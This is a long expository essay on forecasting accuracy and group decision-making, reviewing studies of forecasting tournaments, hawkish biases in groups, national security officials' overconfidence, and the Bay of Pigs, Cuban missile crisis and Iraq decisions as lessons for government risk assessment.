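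*Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* (Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan, 2021) tested combined forecasts as well as individual ones. In the study, 193 people were given eight questions from a later IARPA tournament. Participants made a first guess, revised it after searching the web alone, then discussed the question in an online group chat. Each group had to agree on a forecast, and each member also gave a final private one.

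The researchers combined forecasts by taking medians, which had error scores of 0.31 for first guesses, 0.29 after the web search and 0.16 for the figures the groups agreed on. Discussion therefore seems to have nearly halved the error. Discussion always came last, though, so some of the gain may have come from extra time to think.

The researchers also surveyed people on 29 traits, including age, politics, work and thinking style. They randomly assigned the half of the sample nearest the average to work either with people much like themselves or with people unlike them, in groups of about 5 or about 25. The table gives the scores of their final private forecasts, as estimated by the researchers' model.

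| | Similar members | Diverse members |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of about 25 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Groups of about 5 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Diversity helped members of large groups and hurt members of small ones. Pescetelli and colleagues say they cannot fully account for this result. A large mixed group is more likely to include somebody who knows about the subject, which could explain the benefit in large groups. But that explanation would make diversity useless in small groups, not harmful.

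The interaction between group size and diversity may not be reliable. The researchers had not predicted its direction, and for combined forecasts it was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The study had only one large group of each kind, so a single well-informed or domineering member could have produced much of the difference.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, Chen (2023) found that showing 518 people similar or diverse opinions made no difference to the accuracy of their one-year forecasts. Participants read prepared statements from imaginary teammates and could not discuss them, so the thesis does not directly contradict the earlier result.

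A more robust finding is that combining the medians of several small groups gave better forecasts than the median of one large group. When members were similar, the small groups scored 0.07 and the large group 0.16, where lower is better. Separate groups cannot pass mistakes to one another. A government that can recruit 25 advisers might therefore do better with five panels of five than with one panel of 25, at least if the advisers are similar.

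### The disputed comparison with intelligence analysts

The tournament's most famous result seems to show amateurs beating an institution. *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, states that superforecasters were "over 30% more accurate" than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. David Ignatius had reported a similar claim in the *Washington Post* in November 2013, citing an unnamed participant.

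The main evidence comes from a study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market open only to intelligence analysts. The analysts used points instead of money to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, and the share price served as the group's estimate of the event's probability. On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

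In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, acknowledge that that method combined forecasts from regular forecasters and superforecasters, and that no one has directly compared superforecasters with the analysts' market. They also admit that imprecise language on the company's website added to the confusion.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project took people's latest forecasts and gave more weight to forecasters with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles. It then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, because people who hold different evidence may each be cautious even when their combined evidence justifies more confidence. The analysts' market had no such adjustments and apparently little trading, which makes prices less reliable.

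technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by a research consultancy, argue that this difference explains part of the gap. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also picked the best method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

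The comparison between the two markets is still striking because only the analysts had secret information. Perhaps the secrets were of little use for these questions. But according to a comment on the review, analysts could forecast on any subject, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The results support weighting and adjusting forecasts, which an intelligence agency could also do, more than they support replacing its analysts.

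Intelligence agencies normally make forecasts in written reports rather than prediction markets. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts in 41 such reports with the analysts' market. Each report gave the consensus of leading specialists from several agencies. Since the reports expressed likelihood in words, five other experienced analysts read them and inferred percentages. The market's probabilities were on average 11.4 percentage points closer to the truth than the inferred ones.

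Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and found that the result depended heavily on the five readers. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. They had stated their own forecasts before opening the reports, and those forecasts probably influenced what they inferred. Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 against the market's 0.188. The original study therefore does not show that the market beat the reports, or that a crowd of analysts beat analysts working alone.

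Official reports may be better than their reputation. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and translated the verbal probabilities of 2,013 of them into numbers. These forecasts were very well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and those that did not, but they were underconfident. Events that analysts called unlikely happened even less often than their words implied. If the same pattern held for existential risks, reports would overstate them, but the study covers ordinary political events and does not show whether it does.

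### How these teams differed from a government committee

The tournament teams worked under conditions that few officials enjoy.

| | Tournament teams | Much government work |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Members learned the outcome of most questions within months | Many forecasts are too vague to check, or have no end date |
| Scores | Members saw one another's accuracy, and leaderboards ranked the teams | Agencies rarely keep score |
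| Names | Most members used pseudonyms | Colleagues know one another's rank |
| Leadership | No appointed leader | A chair or manager directs the work |
| Agreement | Each member gave a separate forecast | Members often have to agree on a single text or decision |

Scores are missing partly by choice. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser reject the common excuse that it would be impossible or unwise for US intelligence agencies to check the accuracy of their estimates, and report that the agencies do not do so systematically.

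These conditions should protect teams from several of the failures seen in laboratories. A junior member has less reason to defer to a senior one if nobody knows who is senior. A dissenter can enter a different number, and once the outcome is known, the others can see whom to trust. However, neither Mellers and colleagues nor Horowitz and colleagues tested these conditions separately, so their results do not show which ones mattered.

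The freedom to disagree may matter less for accuracy than it seems. In an experiment by Pescetelli and colleagues, forecasts that groups had to agree on scored 0.12, while those their members gave privately after the same discussion scored 0.15 (lower is better). The difference disappeared when the researchers combined the private forecasts. But these groups didn't have to please a minister or defend an earlier position, as government teams may.

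A committee on existential risk could collect separate estimates under pseudonyms and work without a chair, but it could not get feedback on how accurate those estimates were. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. No one can do this with questions about extinction. The committee could choose members by their record on nearer questions, such as whether any country will report a laboratory leak this year, but it would have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to extinction.

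The volunteers also had only their scores at stake, whereas an official who raises an estimate of some danger from 1% to 10% may force a ministry to pay for precautions, or may embarrass the minister who had called the danger negligible. The tournament did not test how accurate people remain under that kind of pressure.

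## Whether groups and officials are less biased about war

Nuclear war would begin with a decision, or a misjudgement, by a small number of officials. They usually consult advisers and have spent their careers in politics, diplomacy or defence, either of which might protect them from the biases other people show. The forecasting tournaments can't settle this, because most of the forecasters were volunteers and none had to choose a policy. Two later studies are more relevant to government, one of groups making foreign-policy choices and one of military officers and civilian officials judging how likely various statements were to be true.

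### Why common biases may favour hawks

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) listed the biases that psychologists had found in the preceding decades and noticed that nearly all of them favour hawkish choices. By hawkish they mean suspicious and aggressive during a conflict, and slow to trust or cooperate when a settlement is possible. They argue that when a leader hears from a hawk and a dove, these biases make the hawk more convincing to the leader than to an objective observer.

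One such bias is a preference for risk when every option looks like a loss. Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, although the expected loss is the same. With gains they avoid risk, preferring a certain $850 to a 90% chance of $1,000. A leader who is losing a war faces a choice between losses, and may fight on for a slim chance of avoiding defeat.

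Other biases affect how people see an adversary. In a 1967 experiment, people who read essays for or against Fidel Castro tended to think the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers were assigned a side. People similarly attribute a rival's hostile acts to a hostile character, but they attribute its friendly acts to circumstances, so hawkish views seem right whatever the rival does. People also think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when experimenters told them that Palestinians had written it.

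Pseudo-certainty is a less familiar bias on the list. In a game with two stages, players have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They must choose between these prizes before the game starts. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 74% chose the "sure" $30. But the $30 is sure only for players who reach the second stage, so the real choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When people saw the choice in that form, 58% preferred the chance of $45.

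Preparing for war can have the same structure. Suppose a new missile base would cut a country's chance of losing a war from 40% to 20%, but would alarm its neighbour and raise the chance of war from 10% to 30%. The chance of fighting and losing a war would then rise from 4% to 6%. A hawk can point to the base's definite advantage in a war, while a dove has to argue about how likely war is.

The remaining biases on the list are overoptimism, loss aversion and the illusion of transparency, which is the belief that others can see our intentions. Two states may both expect to win the same war. In disarmament talks, each side may give more weight to losing a tenth of its own weapons than to an equal cut by its rival. A state that means no harm may not bother to reassure others because it assumes its good intentions are obvious.

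Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that the experiments behind their list of biases did not involve international conflict. They found no deep reason why the biases should point the same way, and they accept that suspicion is sometimes justified, as suspicion of Hitler would have been in the 1930s.

Some biases on the list can favour doves too. Loss aversion makes people cling to the status quo, which favours peace when a country is not at war. The preference for sure gains should make a winning side more cautious. Since Kahneman and Renshon had no rule for choosing which biases to include, the hawkish pattern is better treated as a hypothesis than as a count of the evidence.

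### Three foreign-policy tasks

These are biases of individuals, but governments usually decide in groups. Critics of psychological theories of international relations argue that individual biases might cancel out or disappear when people decide together, which they call the aggregation problem. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments that tested this by comparing people deciding alone with people deciding in small groups. Some groups had to reach agreement, and others had a leader.

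One task tested whether participants took more risks when the options were described as losses rather than gains. Suppose a plan to evacuate 900 civilians from a war zone will certainly save 300 of them, which means that 600 will die. If people choose a riskier plan more often after reading about the deaths than after reading about the rescues, the wording has changed their choice, although the outcomes are the same. Framing is a useful test of decision-making because researchers can detect an error without deciding which plan is better or what the participants ought to want.

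Participants also judged whether an attack was intended. People tend to assume that others' actions are deliberate, even when the cause may be an accident. This is dangerous if, for example, a stray missile sinks a neighbour's ship and the neighbour's cabinet has an hour to decide how to respond. The remaining task tested for reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because it came from an adversary.

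Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither of the two kinds of group they studied significantly reduced the size of the bias. Diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones, and their members were slightly more likely to disagree with each other.

The experiments found no significant reduction in bias, but groups may have reduced it by too little to detect. Suppose 800 individuals and 800 groups each choose between two options, with half of the individuals and half of the groups seeing each version of the wording, and opinions are fairly evenly divided. The margin of error on the difference between individual and group bias would then be about ten percentage points. If the wording shifted individuals' choices by 20 points, such an experiment would very probably detect a difference if groups removed the whole bias,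 but it could easily miss a reduction of a third. If the real experiments were about this precise, their results are strong evidence that discussion doesn't eliminate these biases, but weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce them a little.

The decision schemes described earlier suggest why a leader might not help. A leader who ignores the other members will be as biased as someone deciding alone. Where members have to agree, majority influence could increase the bias, as in the example of jurors who had read prejudicial stories. If groups are no more biased than individuals, either simple majorities did not decide the outcome or individual opinion was too one-sided for majorities to increase the bias.

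The result for diversity is less surprising given that diversity improves a group's judgement when members make different mistakes. If describing the options in terms of deaths makes nearly everyone more likely to choose the gamble, mixing people of different backgrounds won't remove that bias. Including someone who habitually restates each problem in the opposite terms might help, but a diverse group won't necessarily have such a person.

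Two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Joshua Kertzer applied the findings to Vladimir Putin in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022). He said Putin might take more military risks because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and that discussion with others was unlikely to restrain him. His co-author Carly Wayne said the work challenges the idea that groups are a "panacea".

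The experiments are weak evidence about Putin's advisers, though. The participants were online volunteers who would suffer nothing if they chose badly. They had no intelligence reports, staff or long experience of the adversary, any of which might have improved their choices. They also had no careers to protect and no reason to fear their leader, so they may have been more willing to object than real advisers are.

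The groups also lacked most of the procedures that optimists about institutions have in mind. A defence ministry could require every paper to state both how many people a plan would save and how many would die under it, or have officials assess a peace proposal before they learn who wrote it. Such rules are meant to prevent the bias from arising, rather than rely on members to correct one another afterwards. Kertzer and colleagues tested whether groups with and without a leader remove bias by themselves, so their results don't show how well such rules work.

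### How confident officials are, and how often they are right

Professional experience might still protect officials from bias, even if being in a group doesn't. Friedman (2025) tested this in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collecting 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from bodies such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. All were attending one of four military colleges of Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. In most classes more than 90% took part, so the results do not come only from keen volunteers.

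Each official answered one survey between 2015 and 2023, giving the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned existing facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. The table compares them with forecasters in the Good Judgment Project and with 775 people recruited online.

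| Stated chance | True, for officials | True, for Good Judgment forecasters | True, for people recruited online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | – | – |
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% | – | – |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The comparison with Good Judgment forecasters is unfair to the officials, who were told not to look anything up. The forecasters answered different questions and could do research and revise their answers over weeks. The people recruited online are a better comparison because they took the same survey as one class of officials at the US National War College, but the table's figures for officials come from all the surveys, so the two groups' figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, there is no sign that a career in national security made officials much better calibrated than the public. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports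 that Friedman found similar overconfidence among students and financial professionals.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled the benefit of this knowledge. Of the statements they rated at 90%, 57% were true, so their average score on these was 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. If they had said 57% instead, it would have been about 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

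When officials said a statement was certainly true or certainly false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. This matters for any danger that a government dismisses as impossible. If an adviser tells a leader that an adversary will certainly not respond with nuclear weapons, the leader has reason to ask what that certainty is based on.

A survey full of surprising facts will make almost anyone seem overconfident, and nobody knows whether the statements in these surveys were harder than the judgements officials make at work. But the surveys used more than 250 different questions, and all nineteen classes were overconfident. Officials did no better when they answered in words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgements of fact, although the forecasting questions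 may have been harder.

### A lean towards yes

Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were judging was true. To test this, Friedman wrote pairs of opposite questions and randomly chose which one each person saw. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the questions.

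An official may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. People may also tend to agree with what someone puts to them. Friedman suggests that the same tendency could lead governments to exaggerate threats and both sides in a dispute to expect victory.

The tendency to lean towards yes can make officials overestimate or underestimate danger, depending on how a question is worded. It raises the estimate of risk if a minister asks how likely a laboratory's safeguards are to fail, and lowers it if the minister asks how likely they are to hold. An agency could detect this by giving opposite versions of the question to different analysts and comparing the answers, since neither answer alone would reveal the problem. If the average answers were 30% for failure and 80% for success, dividing each by their sum of 110% would give a rough correction of 27% and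 73%.

### Two minutes of training

In some surveys, Friedman showed about half of the officials, chosen at random, how overconfident earlier classes had been. They spent about two minutes reading this before answering the questions. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). The improvement was about a quarter of the typical spread between officials' scores and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

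Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution, as the average distance between an official's answer and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23. The trained officials still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question would have. Since each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But the training costs almost nothing, and Dartmouth reports that the colleges have since made it part of their core courses.

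The size of the correction does not carry over to rare catastrophes. Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. This suits his surveys, where nearly a third of the statements that officials rated at 10% were true. But it would be absurd for an official who puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1% to move that estimate anywhere near 40%. For such questions, the useful lesson is to doubt claims of certainty and look for a relevant base rate, not to move every estimate towards the middle.

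### Pooling and official review

Friedman scored officials individually and left group judgements to future research. Combining the officials' answers might have removed much of their overconfidence. If three officials give a statement a 90% chance and two give it 10%, each of them is very confident, but their average is 58%. Averaging reduces confidence only when officials disagree; if all five say 90%, the average is also 90%.

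The lean towards yes is different, because the sum of 110% already comes from averages over many officials. Averaging did not remove the error, so it is clearly a shared one.

The surveys also measured quick intuitions, whereas an agency's written assessment usually goes through colleagues and managers before it reaches a minister. Studies of such assessments give mixed results. As the tournament section described, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence forecasts were underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in US National Intelligence Estimates, and found that the early ones were quite overconfident but later ones were better. Friedman suggests that organisations may check their members' overconfidence and sometimes overcorrect it.

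Other explanations are possible. The Canadian analysts wrote about a region they knew well, had time to gather evidence, and may have faced easier questions than the officials in the surveys. Vague wording also protects analysts from blame, so the caution in official reports may reflect their incentives more than their beliefs. We could only tell what the review did by comparing the same analysts' estimates before and after it.

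Even if review works, it may not reach the people who make the final decision. Friedman notes that ministers and other senior officials seldom use the structured methods that ordinary analysts do, and that crises often leave no time for them. Leaders may therefore already feel certain when they receive a cautious report.

### What a test of official groups would need

Neither study tested officials working in groups inside their agencies, which is the setting that matters most. Kertzer and colleagues tested groups of people who were not officials, and Friedman tested officials individually, outside their agencies. A better study would randomly assign officials to work alone, in a group without special procedures, or in a group that followed an agency's usual review. It would record everyone's private estimate before and after any discussion, so that researchers could separate the effect of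 talking from the effect of combining answers.

Friedman suggests using wargames, in which officials act out a crisis, but sees two difficulties. It is hard to vary whether people play alone or in groups while keeping everything else the same, and measuring accuracy would require a very large number of judgements.

A study testing whether groups are less swayed by wording than individuals would need to be large. If wording shifts individuals' choices by 20 percentage points and groups halve that bias, a rough calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,570 individuals and 1,570 groups. This assumes that each person or group makes only one choice and that opinions are fairly evenly divided. With four members to a group, the study would need around 7,800 officials, over four times as many as Friedman recruited in eight years. A practical study would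 have to collect many judgements from each group over weeks or months, and allow for the fact that one group's answers tend to resemble each other.

Such a study would also have to give officials something to lose. Researchers cannot make a simulated war as frightening as a real one, but they could have participants defend their choices to their actual superiors, or let participants' scores affect their reputations. Otherwise, even a study of real officials would be weak evidence of how they behave when an honest estimate would embarrass the person in charge.

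Archives document decisions with real stakes, which experiments lack. In a talk, Kertzer (2022) described records of 2,881 foreign policy discussions that American presidents held with advisers between 1947 and 1988. He and his co-authors estimated how hawkish 1,073 officials were, and argue that advisers' attitudes to the use of force influence what the state does. But presidents choose many of their advisers, and often choose whom to consult in a crisis. A hawkish meeting before a hawkish decision may therefore reflect what the president already wanted, and the records cannot show what the same president would have done alone.

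## How government committees decided under pressure

Crises usually differ in their adversaries, advisers and stakes, so it is hard to tell how much a committee's way of working mattered. Two decisions about Cuba are easier to compare than most. In April 1961, President John F. Kennedy let about 1,400 Cuban exiles land at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. In October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he got them removed without a war. His brother Robert, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and national security adviser McGeorge Bundy took part in both decisions.

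Irving Janis, who proposed the theory of groupthink, treated the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 as a model of how groups fail and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a model of how they succeed. But by the missile crisis, Kennedy also had eighteen months' more experience and new leaders at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

### What officials knew before the Bay of Pigs

The CIA began planning the invasion under President Eisenhower. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, was counting on Cubans to rise against Castro once the exiles landed. He told Kennedy that a quarter of the population would actively support the exiles, according to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998). Yet CIA analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro had massive popular support.

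Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, investigated the failed Bay of Pigs invasion for almost six months. According to the National Security Archive (2026), he found that the agency had no intelligence evidence that many Cubans could or would join the invaders, and that its officials had misled the White House about the chances of success. Bissell's office wrote a rebuttal. But in November 1960, the agency's own planners had thought a landing by 1,500 to 3,000 men was "unachievable" unless the Defense Department took part, the Miami Herald reports. Five months later the CIA ran the operation itself, with fewer men.

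The exiles were originally going to land near the town of Trinidad, where they could escape into the mountains if they failed. Kennedy wanted a quieter landing, so the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamps and eighty miles from the mountains. On 8 April, Kennedy still thought the men could "melt into the mountains".

Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed out the problem to Kennedy. But according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, an official guide to the documents, he asked about it on 29 March, and Bissell replied that a defeated force would have to be withdrawn. If so, Kennedy received the right answer but did not take it in.

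McNamara was also confused about the Chiefs' advice. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that he told an inquiry in May 1961 he had thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred the Bay of Pigs to Trinidad, but they had rated Trinidad higher. General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Chiefs' staff, said his officers had spent at most 48 hours on the new plan and had not studied in detail whether guerrillas could survive in the swamps.

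Officials also had estimates that together implied a low chance of success. Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp in February put the odds against surprising Castro at 85 to 15, and thought the invasion would fail without surprise. If they were right, the chance of success was at most 15%. McNamara later recalled that the chance of uprisings had seemed to be four or five in ten. If success required both surprise and an uprising, the chance was about 7% if the two were independent, and higher if a surprise landing made a revolt more likely. The Chiefs instead told Kennedy that he could expect "initial success".

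### What people understood by "a fair chance"

The Chiefs had first evaluated the plan on 3 February, when the landing site was still Trinidad. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* contains many warnings. Only 18 of the brigade's 826 men had supply duties, and none of its companies had practised landing from the sea. The Chiefs also thought that, without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They nevertheless concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

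Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) puts the Chiefs' private estimate at about 30%, while *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* gives 25%. Gray gave his account in an interview fifteen years after the invasion, so he may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

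Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, describes how differently others read the phrase "a fair chance". McNamara recalled understanding that the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps and one of the Chiefs, said it "should have accomplished the mission". Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. When people at a recent Good Judgment workshop put a number on the phrase, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

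A difference like this can reverse a decision. If failure would harm a government as much as success would benefit it, the operation is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 50%. A minister who reads "fair chance" as 60% will then approve it, and one who reads it as 30% will not. But if failure would do only a quarter as much harm as success would do good, any chance above 20% is enough, so both ministers would approve.

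McNamara's reasoning was closer to this second calculation. He thought the operation had only a marginal chance, but also that the exiles could carry on as guerrillas if they lost, so the world would not see a total defeat. He feared that bringing them back to the United States would look weak. A number in the Chiefs' report might have changed Kennedy's mind, but it would not have corrected McNamara's belief that failure would do little damage.

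Numerical estimates can cause confusion too. In April 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. As Friedman recounts, one CIA official said 95% and another about 60%. Sceptical reviewers gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%, and others clustered around 70% or 80%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". His advisers had avoided the ambiguity of 1961, but they had no agreed way to combine their estimates. Even a simple average would have given him one number to weigh against the risks of a raid.

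### Doubts that stayed out of the discussion

In February 1961, Kennedy told Bundy that he wanted to hear about any differences between the agencies, so he was not asking for unanimity at the start. Two days later, Bundy reported that the CIA and the Defense Department were enthusiastic and that the State Department was much cooler. A chronology reposted by the A-Mark Foundation records both exchanges.

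As the plan advanced, people with doubts rarely pressed them in front of those who could answer. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, wrote to Kennedy in February opposing an invasion. His *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* ended by suggesting ways to soften the effects if Kennedy went ahead. He then said little at meetings because he thought persisting would only earn him a "name as a nuisance". Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, sent Rusk a harsh memo against the plan, but Rusk offered only gentle warnings at meetings.

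On 4 April, Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright, who opposed the invasion, to address the planners. Kennedy then went round the room asking his advisers for what seemed to be a yes or a no, rather than opening a discussion. Nobody said no, though several later claimed to have had serious doubts. Kennedy didn't ask Schlesinger until after the meeting. A week later, Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind, and told him not to push the matter further.

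Groupthink describes some of this well. Members censored themselves, a public vote made them appear to agree, and Robert Kennedy acted as what Janis called a mindguard. But the officials' careers and roles explain much of the silence more simply. The Chiefs regarded the operation as the CIA's business and did not think it was their place to criticise it. Rusk may have feared that the White House would think him soft. People with such reasons would have kept quiet even in a group with no team spirit.

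Bad planning may not have been the only cause of the defeat. The night before the landing, Kennedy cancelled a second air strike on Rusk's advice, when neither McNamara nor the Chiefs were present. Colonel Jack Hawkins, who led the military side of the operation, wrote that this decision doomed it. McNamara responded to such claims by saying that even a dawn strike would probably not have given the exiles complete control of the air.

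The official inquiry was not independent. Its four members included Robert Kennedy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, who was one of the Chiefs, and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Dulles was in the room when McNamara told the inquiry that the CIA had not been selling the plan. Even so, the inquiry concluded that the Chiefs had given the impression of approving the plan despite their reservations.

### From an air strike to a blockade

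On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers later known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. On the first day they mostly discussed how large an air strike should be, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly destroy the missiles. That evening, McNamara raised the possibility of a naval blockade.

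Over the next four days, opinion moved towards the blockade. An air strike would kill Soviet soldiers and might lead the Soviet Union to attack Berlin. Some members objected that a surprise attack on a small country would resemble Pearl Harbor. A blockade would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider, and Kennedy could still order a strike later. The Chiefs continued to recommend an attack.

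Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. The next day, the general who would have commanded the air strike told him it could destroy at most about 90% of the known missiles. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

Janis credited several changes in how Kennedy's advisers worked:

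- Members examined the whole problem instead of speaking only for their own departments.
- Robert Kennedy and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen had the job of challenging weak arguments.
- The committee brought in outside experts and set aside the usual rules of rank and agenda.
- Subgroups drafted rival plans and criticised one another's work.
- Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that members would not simply follow him.

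These changes fit the failures of 1961. A subgroup assigned to write the case against the Bay of Pigs invasion would have had good reason to look at a map and find the swamps. If Kennedy had missed the 4 April meeting, nobody would have had to oppose the plan in front of him.

### What the recordings show

Janis first published his account in 1972, when he had to rely largely on memoirs and interviews. But Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians published full transcripts in 1997. The recordings weaken the idea that good procedure produced the outcome. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, concluded from them that Robert Kennedy had been far more hawkish than his memoir suggested, and that the president repeatedly resisted his advisers' pressure for military action.

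The clearest example comes from 27 October, when Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm opposed a trade, partly because it would offend America's allies. Kennedy thought a war over missiles with little military value would be hard to justify. That evening he and a handful of advisers agreed on a secret offer to remove them, without telling most of the committee. The same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy did not order the retaliation that his advisers had agreed on earlier.

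The recordings do not rule out a large role for the committee. Kennedy favoured an air strike on the first day but changed his mind during a week of argument. Several of the discussions that Janis valued most took place at the State Department without the president, and nobody recorded them. The committee may have helped persuade Kennedy against an air strike early in the crisis, although he may also have kept it from a wider war at the end.

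### What ExComm did not know

The committee believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. It also did not know that they had around 100 warheads for short-range nuclear weapons. At a conference in Havana in 1992, Soviet veterans first disclosed that such weapons had been in Cuba. Moscow had told its commander not to use them without permission, but no one can say whether that order would have been obeyed once American marines were coming ashore.

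On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, until Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him. Other veterans have disputed parts of this account.

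ExComm made what looks like a good choice despite badly mistaken beliefs. Its caution protected it from dangers it had not identified. However, the blockade also led to the encounter with B-59, and no procedure in Washington could have ensured that Arkhipov was aboard. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

A single peaceful outcome is weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose careful deliberation would have avoided war 90% of the time and careless deliberation 70% of the time. The absence of war would then multiply the odds that the deliberation was careful by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which would raise an initial probability of 50% to 56%.

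### Leaders, advisers and the invasion of Iraq

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush had one of the most experienced foreign-policy teams in decades. Vice President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell had both helped run the 1991 Gulf War under Bush's father. Yet the administration barely examined what might go wrong after a quick victory. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that this was partly because Bush himself had almost no background in foreign policy.

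The argument adapts an economic model in which a principal, here the president, relies on agents who know more and may want something different. An experienced president can spot the gaps in a plan, and advisers who expect hard questions check their work before presenting it. An inexperienced president may be unable to judge a plan even after a full briefing, just as most patients can't judge a surgeon's decisions. Advisers then gain real control over policy, which can make them overconfident, and they have less reason to investigate alternatives.

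Experience may also affect which opinions a president hears. Disagreeing openly with a famous adviser is politically riskier for an inexperienced president, who may prefer to keep that adviser out of the discussion. Other advisers may overstate how certain their plans are because they think the president wants a clear consensus.

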